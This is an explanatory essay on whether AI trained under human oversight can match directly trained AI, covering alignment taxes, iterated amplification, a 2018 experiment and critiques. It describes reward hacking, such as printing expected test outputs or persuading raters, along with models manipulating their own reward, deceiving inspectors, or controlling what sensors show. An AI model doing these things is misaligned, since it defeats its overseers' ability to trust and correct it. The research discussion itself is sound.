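# Can AI trained under human oversight match AI trained without it?

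## What competitiveness means and what an aligned system is compared with

Most alignment researchers call an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what the people it works for want it to do. A method of building aligned systems is competitive if the systems are about as capable as the ones developers would otherwise build, and if the method doesn't require more money, computation or time than developers can spare. AI companies and states compete with one another, so they may not use a method that falls far short of the alternatives, however safe it is. Most of the argument is about whether a network trained on the judgments of an overseer (a human, a human helped by AI, or an AI judge standing in for a human) can match one trained on whatever signal gives the best performance.

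Suppose a company takes a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text, and trains two copies of it to write software. An automatic test suite runs each program the first copy writes and gives a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The second copy works on the same tasks, but an experienced programmer reads each program and scores it by whether she would let it run on her own machines. After equal numbers of attempts, the company gives both copies a thousand new tasks and counts the solutions that work. If the first copy solves 800 and the second solves 700, oversight has reduced performance. If both solve 800, oversight may still have made training more expensive, for example if the programmer's wages doubled the cost. The second copy could also solve more tasks than the first, because the programmer notices faults for which nobody wrote a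 test.

### Where the reward comes from

Both copies are trained with reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt, the attempt is given a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the reward comes from an automatic check, as it does for the first copy, the technique is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits sums with known answers, programs with tests, and formal proofs, where a computer can run millions of checks without human involvement.

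No programmer can read millions of programs, so the second copy's training needs a substitute for her. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies one. People first write example answers, which the network learns to imitate. Then the network produces several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and in the usual formulation the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

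$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

When a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A two-point lead means about an 88% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response. Once the reward model is trained, the language model trains against it, and people return only to evaluate the result or supply new comparisons. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge makes the comparisons, usually by applying principles that people have written. Each comparison is much cheaper, but people influence the training signal less directly.

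All of these signals have errors, and reinforcement learning tends to find them. In reward hacking, the model earns reward by exploiting an error in the signal instead of doing the task. For example, a program can recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs. An answer can persuade a tired rater by sounding confident, or get a high score from an AI judge by using a phrase the judge overrates. Automatic checks are exact, but they often test only part of what people wanted.

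### The unaligned benchmark

In *Scalable AI control* (2017), Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, stated the competitiveness requirement as a comparison. He started from a "benchmark AI", meaning whatever kind of system actually works, and asked for an "aligned analog" of it. The analog has to be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and it has to remain so as the ingredients improve, so that a better learning algorithm or a larger network helps the aligned version as much as the original. Christiano noted that this sets a different problem for each possible AI.

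His reasons were mostly about incentives. Nearly everyone would be content to use the analog if it exists. Without it, developers would have a motive to skimp on alignment, unaligned AI would gain influence, and society would face a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close researchers came to building the analog.

In practice this means picking one specific algorithm, working out how it would cause trouble, and changing only the part responsible. Suppose the benchmark is a planning agent. One network predicts what the agent's cameras and other sensors will report after any sequence of actions, a procedure searches through possible sequences, and a reward network trained on people's scores picks the ones people would rate highest. This works while the plans are simple. Once the plans become too complicated for the raters to follow, the raters can only judge whether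 the predicted sensor reports look good, and it is often easier to control what a camera shows than to improve what is in front of it. A safe variant would keep the prediction and the search but replace the raters with an overseer who can still follow the plan, such as a human who consults many copies of the model (an idea called amplification).

The unaligned agent in this example also learns from human ratings. "Direct training" means training a system without requiring an overseer to understand or approve of what it does, so it can still use human ratings if they are the signal that works.

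This is why the choice of benchmark matters. In arithmetic or programming, the unaligned rival trains on a signal close to the truth, and an overseer has to match that. In city planning, getting such a signal would mean building several thousand cities and waiting thirty years. A developer who wants a superhuman planner must instead train it on a proxy that it can hack, such as planners' ratings, clicks or sales of the plans. The comparison is then between two imperfect signals, and the overseer's judgment may well be the better one. The aligned system could still lose the market to a rival that plans worse cities if buyers also judge plans by their looks.

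The choice of baseline can determine whether human oversight appears to help or hurt performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, reported that human evaluators on average preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained by RLHF, to the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Against that baseline, human feedback appears to improve performance. But a raw pretrained model is a weak baseline, since hardly any competitor would ship one as an assistant, and the comparison doesn't show how InstructGPT would have fared against a model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning on some other signal.

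Researchers can also drift into comparing a safe system only with other safe systems. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed getting useful work out of language models by having them predict what capable humans would write. They acknowledged that this might require extra resources for tools that inspect a network's internals, but argued that every other safe approach using language models would need the same tools and so would require no fewer resources. This is a fair comparison among safe approaches, but Christiano's benchmark represents a developer who skips the tools and spends no resources on them.

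### How small the overhead could be

In Arbital's *AI control on cheap*, Christiano set himself the ambitious target of a modest additive overhead, one that does not grow with the difficulty of the task or the capability of the system. If alignment always added $50 million, it would raise the cost of a $100 million project by 50% and that of a $10 billion project by 0.5%.

The essay compares two agents. One learns from an easily measured reward $R$, such as the money it earned. The other learns from the approval $A$ of an overseer, who may spend hours evaluating a decision that took the agent a minute. Christiano separately considers two things that could go wrong for the second agent.

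First, it might learn worse behaviour. Let $V$ be how good an action really is by our lights. Christiano's condition is that for every action $a$ and any evidence $E$ the agent might have,

$$\mathbb{E}[A(a) \mid E] = \mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid E]$$

If the agent's best guess about approval always equals its best guess about real value, then maximising approval also maximises real value, and the agent loses nothing by training on approval. An imperfect overseer can meet this condition if she takes into account everything relevant that the agent can tell. Christiano found this plausible, though far from certain, because she has more time than the agent and several AI assistants as strong as it is. The finished agent also runs no slower, because the lengthy deliberation happens only while the developers gather training data.

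Second, that data might be too expensive. Here the essay offers a trick. Give the agent the cheap reward $R$ on every trial, consult the overseer on only a small random fraction $\varepsilon$ of trials, and on those add a correction of $(A - R)/\varepsilon$. The average reward is then

$$R + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{A - R}{\varepsilon} = A$$

which is exactly the overseer's approval, at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the overseer's time. To put invented numbers on it, say the agent makes a sale by misleading a customer. The sale is worth $R = 1$, the overseer would give it $A = 0.2$, and she looks at one trial in a hundred. On 99 trials the agent collects 1. On the hundredth it collects $1 - 80 = -79$. The average comes to 0.2.

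The trick saves labour but makes the reward noisier, which slows learning. The standard deviation of the resulting reward is about $|A - R|/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or 8 in the example, where the average reward is 0.2. If $R$ nearly agrees with the overseer, the noise is small and $\varepsilon$ can be tiny. The two disagree most when the agent is hacking $R$, so the method is least efficient in the cases that motivated oversight. Christiano's remedy is to train a separate model to predict the overseer's approval and to correct that prediction instead of $R$. The extra work then depends on how hard it is to learn what people approve of, and little on how hard the task is.

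Christiano called the argument informal, and it depends on a hope about scaling that nobody has confirmed or refuted. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* makes a comparison with cryptography, where defenders were lucky that the attacker's work grows exponentially with the length of the key. If the relation had been quadratic, secure communication would have carried a much heavier overhead. According to that essay, it is still unknown how the reliability of alignment depends on resources such as training computation. Christiano suspected that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more, or even twice as much, but he aimed for no extra cost because supposedly minor inefficiencies tend to turn out to be crippling.

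### Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, gave the two halves of the problem their names. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal on its alignment and on two kinds of competitiveness:

- **Training competitiveness** asks whether a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could afford to carry out the training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead".
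- **Performance competitiveness** asks whether the proposal, if it succeeded, would satisfy the use cases for advanced AI, for example by filling the economic niches that people want artificial general intelligence to fill.

The phrase "if it succeeded" distinguishes the two kinds of competitiveness, because performance competitiveness assumes the system has been built and ignores what it took to build it. Hubinger insisted on some competitiveness because doing nothing is also perfectly safe but doesn't change what everyone else builds.

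A scheme can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a company with a six-month lead wants a model that designs industrial catalysts. Under its first plan, a chemist spends two working days on each of 100,000 designs before the model gets its reward. With 500 chemists, that takes 400 working days, or more than a year and a half. The finished model may be the best catalyst designer in the world, so the plan passes on performance, but it fails on training because the company's lead ran out about a year earlier.

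Under the second plan, a chemist reviews each design for ten minutes and rewards it only if she can follow its rationale in that time. The same 500 people finish within a week, and the company keeps its lead. But if the catalysts worth paying for rest on reasoning that takes a day to follow, the model learns to leave them out and customers go elsewhere, so the plan is competitive in training but not in performance.

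If the company had been two years ahead, the first plan would have passed both tests. Training competitiveness depends on the developer's lead as well as the procedure, so a judgment about it may not hold once competition intensifies.

The 2023 language-model proposal has the same structure as the second plan. Hubinger and colleagues expected it to need few additional resources, since it starts from the pretrained models that everyone already uses. They also acknowledged that a model that only predicts humans can do no more than a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years, and that other kinds of AI would outperform it above that level.

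### Other ways to divide the question

That 2023 work renamed training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness" and changed its definition. A proposal now fails if it is significantly harder to implement than competing alternatives, for instance because it needs far more data or computation. The definition no longer mentions any developer's lead. The standard for performance competitiveness also changed, from whether the system could do the work people want done (2020) to whether other AI systems would easily outcompete it (2023). A model that did every job well would meet the older standard but could fail the newer one if a rival did every job better.

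Two months before Hubinger's overview, Daniel Kokotajlo published *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group. He called a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals or better, cost-competitive if it costs less to build or operate, and date-competitive if it can arrive sooner than they do, or not much later. He included the third category because which weakness would make a system lose depends on the kind of race. If one AI project could suddenly pull away from all others, a system twice as capable at half the price would still lose by arriving 100 days late. If AI agents came to dominate the economy over several decades, a 100-day delay would hardly matter, and small differences in cost and quality would have time to add up.

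Competitiveness can also be described in terms of an alignment tax, which is whatever extra a developer must spend or give up to make a system aligned rather than unaligned. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, and Christiano popularised it. *Alignment Tax*, a forum entry by markovial and Dakara, includes developer time, computation and lost performance in the tax as well as money. The tax could range from zero, which would leave no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to so high that aligning a system makes it useless. If the tax falls between these extremes, societies can find the will to accept it or do research that lowers it.

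Leike divided the alignment tax into three kinds. One is the performance tax, which exists when the unaligned model scores $Z$ on some capability and the aligned model scores $Z' < Z$. He proposed measuring it by the extra computation the aligned model needs, when answering, to score $Z$. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four on a tenth of its tasks, Leike put the tax at 40%, though by the method of his first example it should be 30%, since the model would have written one of the four answers anyway. The measure is attractive because it expresses a loss of quality as an amount of computation. However, it requires someone who can tell which answer is best, which is easy with a test suite and hard in city planning, and it gives no finite figure when no number of attempts closes the gap.

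A development tax is the researchers' time, computation and human raters' pay needed to align a model. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT it was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. This delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by late 2022, when OpenAI could reuse much of its data and code. Leike did not expect it to stay that short, because models doing work that humans struggle to evaluate would need new methods of oversight.

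These vocabularies overlap, but they differ, most of all in how they treat the cost of running the finished system. Kokotajlo counts it as cost, Leike converts lost performance into running cost, and Hubinger's definitions don't explicitly cover it.

| What the comparison concerns | Hubinger, 2020 | Hubinger and colleagues, 2023 | Kokotajlo, 2020 | Leike, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, labour and computation to build the system | Training | Implementation | Cost | Development tax |
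| Delay before the system is ready | Training, through the lost lead | Implementation, if at all | Date | Time-to-deployment tax |
| What the finished system can do | Performance | Performance | Performance | Performance tax |
| Cost of running the finished system | No explicit place | No explicit place | Cost | Performance tax, when measured in computation |

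## The case that oversight-based training can keep pace

An overseer who never improves will eventually hold the model back, because it will produce work she can't follow. Christiano proposes amplification, which gives her copies of the model as assistants so that she improves along with it. Copies of a weak model are little use to her, but she can judge its work without them. As the model gets stronger, they can read ten thousand lines of code for her, list the places where something might go wrong, and explain each one until she understands it.

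In this arrangement the model does most of the oversight. According to Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, the human inspects some aspects of a new model's reasoning and the assistants inspect most of it. Oversight then mainly requires computation, which developers can buy more easily than experts' time. A better learning algorithm improves both the overseer and the model, so the aligned system should benefit from progress in machine learning about as much as its rivals do.

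Christiano wanted AI trained with iterated amplification to fully match AI trained without it. In his comments on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), he hoped that developers would use the method whenever they trained a system with deep learning, and that the results would "look basically the same as the unaligned AIs" they would otherwise have trained. A system that helped people in important ways without making full use of the available techniques, data and computation would count as a partial success.

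### How iterated amplification works

The method is called iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, illustrated it with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A planner who judges them unaided may judge badly, and data on how such designs turn out would take ten years to arrive. But she can put narrower questions to copies of the current model, M, such as which design serves more people, what each would cost to maintain, and what could go wrong. Training then goes like this:

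1. The human, H, receives a question Q. She thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help, and a copy of M answers it. She reads the answer and asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions she writes her answer, A, to the original question.
2. Developers train M to produce A when it sees Q, without any help from H or from other copies.
3. H receives new questions, and this time her assistants are copies of the improved M.

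Step 1 is amplification and step 2 is distillation. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the combined system of a human and the model she consults.

At the start M answers at random, so H gets gibberish from her assistants and can answer only the questions she could answer alone. M learns those answers first. H can then answer questions that break down into ones M has learned to answer. M learns those answers too, and the range of questions it can answer grows. H applies her values when she combines the subanswers, for example when she decides how much disruption a cheaper tram line is worth. Nobody has to write those values down as a reward function, because M learns them from her answers.

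Developers use the subquestions only to generate training data. The finished M answers in one pass, and it may have learned a shortcut that differs completely from H's way of dividing the problem. This helps with performance competitiveness, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it whole, and a deployed system that had to consult thousands of copies of itself would be expensive to run. Training still depends on dividing the problem, however. With unlimited training, M would imitate HCH, an endless tree of humans who delegate subquestions to one another, so the method is limited to what such delegation can achieve.

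### When the loop makes progress

The 2020 explainer states the condition for progress in simple notation. A model has some level of ability $X$. Amplification raises it by $a$ and distillation loses $d$, because M never copies its teacher perfectly. After round $n$,

$$X_{n+1} = X_n + a_n - d_n$$

The loop makes progress only while $a_n > d_n$. Here are three rounds with invented numbers, where ability is the number of problems solved on a fixed test of 100:

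| Round | M at the start | H with copies of M | M after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 32 | 27 |
| 2 | 27 | 37 | 32 |
| 3 | 32 | 39 | 34 |

The loss is 5 problems each round, while the gain falls from 12 to 10 to 7. If the gain falls to 5 in the fourth round, M stays at 34 however long the developers continue, well short of a directly trained rival that solves 60. M can match that rival only if the gain exceeds the loss at every level up to 60.

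Christiano and colleagues thought the first half of this condition was easy to meet. The collaboration between H and the copies doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, M still has something to learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite being slowed down by office politics and conflicting incentives, which the copies don't have.

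The table also shows why the overseer might stay in control. In round 2 the overseer solves 37 problems, and the model she is training ends up solving 32. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes this as two steps forward and one step back. Because the new model is weaker than its overseer, she should be able to see through any plan it makes against her if she examines it thoroughly. Thorough examinations take a lot of work, so she does them at random and penalises subversion heavily.

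Christiano also argued informally that the loop reaches the state of the art. His argument assumes that for every level of ability below the maximum, amplification can lift some weaker agent past it, that a better assistant never makes the amplified system worse, and that distillation preserves everything in the overseer's ability that the learning algorithm can learn. If all this holds, the loop can't settle below the learning algorithm's limit, because amplification would push the overseer past any lower level and distillation would raise M past it too. The final model would then be as good as that algorithm could make it with any training signal. The last assumption is strong, because it sets $d$ to zero for anything the algorithm can learn. The argument also treats ability as if it had clear levels, whereas real models are often better than one another at different things.

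The extra computation depends on how often developers call on the overseer. If $s$ is the slowdown from safety measures such as learning a reward model, $f$ is the fraction of M's attempts that the overseer evaluates, and $c$ is the cost of one evaluation relative to one attempt, then

$$\text{overhead} \approx s + f \times c$$

Suppose safety measures slow training by 5%, and each evaluation by the overseer costs 1,000 times as much as an attempt, but she evaluates only one attempt in 10,000. Her evaluations add 10%, so the total overhead is 15%. If she had to evaluate one attempt in 100, the overhead would be 1,005%, and nobody would use the method.

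Training a new model from scratch in every round could add much more. Ten rounds would cost ten times as much as one if every model cost the same, but if each model cost five times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would add only about 25% to the cost of the last. Christiano preferred a single model that developers improve and consult at the same time. In a comment on the 2020 explainer, he said that the rounds then take exactly as long as ordinary training. But a model that helps set its own reward may learn to manipulate it, and the manipulated reward would then encourage more manipulation. Using an older version of M as the assistant reduces this risk.

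### What AlphaGo Zero shows

A loop of this kind had already produced AlphaGo Zero, the strongest Go player in the world. DeepMind's October 2017 announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), described a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance without human input. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017), the program began with no knowledge of Go strategy and in three days found strategies that humans had not discovered in thousands of years.

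In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, published the day after DeepMind's announcement, Christiano explains that AlphaGo Zero learns two functions of the board position. One, $p$, predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and the other, $v$, predicts who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations and uses $p$ and $v$ to decide which to explore. The search usually finds a better move than $p$ would have picked by itself. Training then adjusts $p$ to predict the move the search found, so that later searches can start from a better guess.

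In this loop, search is the amplification step and learning is the distillation step. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and reached the top level of play, which answers the worry that a model trained on its own slower deliberations can't get far beyond where it started. The approach doesn't depend on having two players either. Christiano pointed to MuZero, a later DeepMind program that used the same framework on single-player games.

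Go differs from transit planning, though, because every game ends with a winner. If $v$ is wrong about a position, the results of games will correct it. Commenting on a January 2019 repost of his essay, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable. Even random play produces a winner the program can learn from, but a human who consults copies of M gets no final score. The loop still has some contact with reality, because H answers simple questions without help at the bottom of the tree. But if H and M share a mistaken idea about which transit designs work, nothing in the loop will correct it.

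In Go, ability and alignment are also hard to tell apart. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observed that people judge a Go program only by how well it wins, so a better program is also doing more of what its developers wanted. A planning model, however, could become much better at planning while caring less about what its users want. Christiano accepted that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment, but he hoped that letting a well-intentioned model think for longer would. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that the loop can produce top performance when a score is available, but it provides little evidence about whether the loop can do so without one or keep the system aligned.

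### Imitation, approval and reward modelling

In the setup described so far, M learns by copying the amplified overseer's answers. Hubinger compared this with other ways of learning from the same overseer, and expected M to learn more efficiently with some than with others.

With **imitation**, M's reward is how closely its answer matches the one from Amp(M), which a computer can calculate automatically. Training is efficient if each answer carries enough information. Hubinger thought answers probably would carry enough for highly cognitive work such as general-purpose decision-making, but probably wouldn't for fine motor control. H also doesn't have to take part in every example, because M can stand in for her on some questions, more often where it is confident.

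With **approval**, M proposes an answer and Amp(M) scores it. Since judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, Hubinger expected approval to be a richer signal and to speed up learning. He wasn't sure, because a strong language model that measures how far two answers differ might provide an equally rich signal that is easier to optimise. Approval also lets M suggest ideas that no human would have had, but M can learn to suggest bad ideas that sound convincing. Developers will notice bad ideas that fail quickly, but ones that take years to fail will make the method look more competitive than it is.

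**Recursive reward modelling**, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), extends training on human approval to longer tasks. As in RLHF, the agent trains against a reward model that learns from human feedback, but agents from earlier rounds help people give that feedback. For example, a planner giving feedback on an agent's design for a transit system might use three earlier agents to forecast passenger numbers, check the budget and look for safety problems.

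With reward modelling, people only have to evaluate the agent's work, not demonstrate the task. The reward can also cover a long series of actions, so the agent can learn plans whose first steps look unpromising. Hubinger expected this to help with working out which earlier actions led to a good result (credit assignment), where step-by-step approval might work less well. But reward modelling has to work for a general system that handles many poorly defined tasks, which is harder than making it work for one. And if the agents in the chain each come to care about the final result, they may compete for influence over it, which would hurt performance as well as alignment.

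Two of Hubinger's proposals use ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first, M imitates Amp(M) and also earns a reward for how well Amp(M) does in some environment, such as a game or a simulation. The reward speeds up learning, but developers also have to run the environment. Imitation gives M a signal even on attempts that earn no reward, so the combination could be more efficient than reinforcement learning alone. In the second, developers train a separate agent by reinforcement learning with few restrictions. They train M to tell the human whatever she needs to know to predict that agent's behaviour, then discard the agent and deploy M. This lets them use direct training for the hard part, but they have to train two models, and M may fail to explain the agent.

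Whichever signal they choose, developers also need to check that M isn't deceptive or otherwise dangerous. In Hubinger's proposals, the amplified overseer does this by inspecting M, including its internal workings. If M's internals are too opaque for it ever to pass, training is uncompetitive however fast M learns. Training M to pass the check makes passing more likely, but it may take much more of the overseer's time and may teach M to look safe when inspected without being safe.

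### The 2018 experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, tested the loop on five small algorithmic problems. In each, the model X (their name for M) receives a large set of facts, such as the edges of a graph, and answers questions about them. The researchers wrote a program to act as H, so no humans took part. The program could break each question into easier ones but did not solve the problems directly.

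| Task | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a shuffle of 64 items send item $x$ after up to 63 repeats? | Ask about half as many repeats, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Ask for the values of the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-bit strings that match a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
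| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another in a network of 64 points? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains $x$? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then for that point's label | 20,000 |

Take a shuffle $\sigma$ repeated 13 times. H uses the identity

$$\sigma^{13}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^{6}(\sigma^{6}(x)))$$

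To find where thirteen repeats of a shuffle send $x$, H asks X where six repeats send $x$, and X answers $y$. H then asks where six repeats send $y$, X answers $z$, and H looks up where a single shuffle sends $z$. If X is right about six repeats 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, the amplified system (H with X's help) is right about thirteen repeats roughly 94% of the time. In training, the amplified system was likewise slightly less accurate on each harder class of questions than X was on the class below, and X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. X still learned the hardest class despite these errors.

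To save calls to H, the researchers trained a second network, H′, to imitate how H divides questions and combines answers. Four processes ran in parallel: H answered some questions with X's help, H′ learned from the records, H′ and X together answered many more questions, and X learned from those answers. The problem size started at 8 and increased, up to 64, whenever X could predict its training answers at least 85% of the time. To keep training stable, the copy of X that helped H and H′ was an average of X's recent versions, which loosely resembles consulting an older copy.

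The researchers compared amplification with supervised learning, training the same kind of network on the true answers. This is a demanding benchmark, because amplification is meant for problems whose true answers nobody has. Amplification solved all five tasks, with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question than supervised learning. Producing one training answer meant running both X and H′ between 3 and 10 times, and X then trained on that answer about 10 times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. Another processor produced the answers in parallel, so training took no more wall-clock time.

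Amplification needed much less expert input than supervised learning. Supervised learning required tens of millions of true answers, whereas amplification required the expert, H, to show how to divide questions only thousands or tens of thousands of times. If the expert is a person, this difference could determine whether training is affordable. Christiano and colleagues expected the difference to persist in realistic tasks, since dividing a problem with help from the model, X, is never harder than solving it alone, but they also expected those tasks to need far more examples.

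Doubling the computation is about the most that Christiano thought society could cope with, so the result is encouraging for training competitiveness. But the experiment was easy in important ways. The researchers chose problems with a known, exact way to divide them. Their H never made a mistake, and it always got the right answer when it asked for a basic fact, such as where a single shuffle sends an item. They also picked the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask was reasonably common among them, which would be hard to do in transit planning. They said the experiments do not show whether humans can divide up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a network could learn to imitate humans doing so.

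The experiment also used supervised learning throughout, but the researchers suspected that many important applications would need a reward function learned from the amplified overseer. Tracing paths through a graph creates no incentive for deception, so they didn't need the safety checks in Hubinger's proposals. The doubling therefore includes the extra work of amplification but not the work of making sure that distillation is safe.

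Later work has tested parts of the idea on language models. *EnsemW2S* (2025) repeatedly trained weak models on data at a human level of difficulty and combined their predictions for each token (a word or part of a word). The combined models then supervised a stronger model, which improved on both familiar and new kinds of data. This supports the claim that several weak models can make a better teacher together, but the study did not test the full loop because the stronger model did not then join its overseers.

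### Christiano's odds

In March 2017, Christiano thought there was "a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%" that this basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents by model-free reinforcement learning, in which agents learn what to do from reward without planning ahead through an explicit model of the world. His estimate did not cover agents that do plan this way, which he considered a likely obstacle.

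In the discussion under the 2019 repost, he also put the chance that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50%. This claim is much broader than his other 50% estimate, because things could turn out fine without amplification, for instance if some other method worked or if alignment proved easy. Wei Dai, another participant, asked whether the figure covered all threats to humanity or only AI, and whether "fine" meant survival or a nearly ideal future. A third participant, Ofer, doubted that anyone could make distillation safe without falling well behind developers who skipped the precautions.

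In August 2019, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* described him as "relatively optimistic" about iterated amplification, without giving a number. It added that even if the method failed, work on it would probably help with problems that other approaches share. By the spring of 2021 Christiano had left OpenAI, and he explained in *AMA* that he did so largely to spend more time on conceptual and theoretical questions in alignment.

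## The case that oversight-based training will be slower and more convoluted

Christiano put the chance of success at 50%, and much of the case against him is about time. Direct training needs a task, a score and a learning algorithm. Oversight-based training also needs people, copies of the model to help them, checks on those copies, and an inspection of the finished system. Even if all this could eventually work, a rival who skips it might finish first.

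### Human time

Suppose a developer trains an agent for 10 million episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task), and a person needs five minutes to judge each one. The judging would take about 833,000 hours. Five hundred people working 40 hours a week would need about 42 weeks, and at $50 an hour their wages would total roughly $42 million. A rival that scores its episodes with an automatic test avoids both the wages and the wait for human judgments.

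The usual reply is to have people judge a sample of episodes and have a reward model or an AI judge score the rest. Judging one episode in a thousand takes 833 hours, or less than two hours for each of the same 500 people. Developers who use RLHF and RLAIF already work this way, so the reply is convincing when judgments are quick, but it is weaker when they are slow. If a transit plan takes a full working day to assess, judging one in a thousand still takes 80,000 hours, or a year's work for 40 people.

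Sampling also lets errors through. Suppose the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, which the agent at first gives in one episode in 100,000. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 episodes people read contains it. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded behaviour more common. Once it appears in 1% of episodes, a sample of the same size will contain about a hundred cases, and the developer can correct the reward model. By then the developer has spent compute training the behaviour in and must spend more to train it out, so delay offsets some of the labour saved by sampling. If people also overrate these answers, reading more episodes won't help.

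Human judgment is also needed after training. In a 2018 discussion of Christiano's agenda, one commenter pointed out that a deployed system needs new feedback whenever the world changes, and that people may be hopelessly slow compared with the AI they are correcting. The developer must then either fall behind or continue without enough feedback. Christiano agreed that new feedback is needed and that an unaligned system has an advantage because its new training data can come straight from the world. He still thought it more likely than not that people could end up answering only very small questions, or none. That estimate assumes that iterated amplification works at all, which sceptics of the method doubt.

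### Repeated answers and shared mistakes

An overseer who relies on assistants inherits their mistakes. If each step of a job has a 1% chance of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the result, a 100-step job succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

*My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes a remedy called reliability amplification: several copies answer each subquestion, and the overseer takes the majority answer. With three independent copies, each wrong with probability $p$, the majority is wrong with probability

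$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For $p = 0.01$ this is about 0.0003, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises to about 97%. But this requires three times the computation, which the explainer concedes would probably slow the growth of the system's abilities.

The arithmetic favors the optimists more than it first appears to, because longer jobs need only slightly more repetition. A job of 10,000 steps would succeed only 5% of the time with three answers per step, but about 91% of the time with five. Only the overseer's evaluations have to be repeated, since the finished model still answers once. If those evaluations had added 10% to the cost of training, tripling them would make it 30%.

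All of this depends on the copies making different mistakes. Copies of one model have learned from the same data, so a question that confuses one of them will often confuse the others. Suppose each copy is still wrong 1% of the time, but some of its errors occur on questions where every copy fails together:

| Share of errors common to all three copies | Chance that 100 steps all succeed |
|---|---|
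| None | 97% |
| A tenth | 88% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 37% |

If the copies share all their errors, the developer pays three times as much without improving the chance of success. Even if they share only a tenth of their errors, that chance can't rise above about 90%, however many copies vote. Another commenter in the 2018 discussion thought errors were more likely to be shared, because an AI with a mistaken picture of the world will make the same mistake in many small decisions.

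Some inputs might make every copy fail, just as a subtly altered photograph can fool an image classifier that is usually right. The 2020 explainer describes a second remedy for these inputs, called security amplification. The system splits its input into pieces so small that no copy sees enough to be misled, on the assumption that dangerous inputs are rare and complicated. A copy answering a question about the Roman Empire, for example, would see one sentence of a history book rather than the whole internet. But smaller pieces mean more steps, each with a chance of error, and make it harder for the overseer to understand what the model she is training is doing. The two remedies conflict, so a developer who needs both has to find a balance by experiment.

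### Yudkowsky's doubts about recursion

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would find that balance quickly. In exchanges with Christiano in 2018, he said he understood the plan to allow about six months of extra work to make a recursive stack of learners run reliably, and he expected it to take far longer. He compared the problem to training generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. Researchers struggled to make even those two networks train stably together. Yudkowsky argued that in a world where Christiano's recursion worked on the first try, generative adversarial networks would have too.

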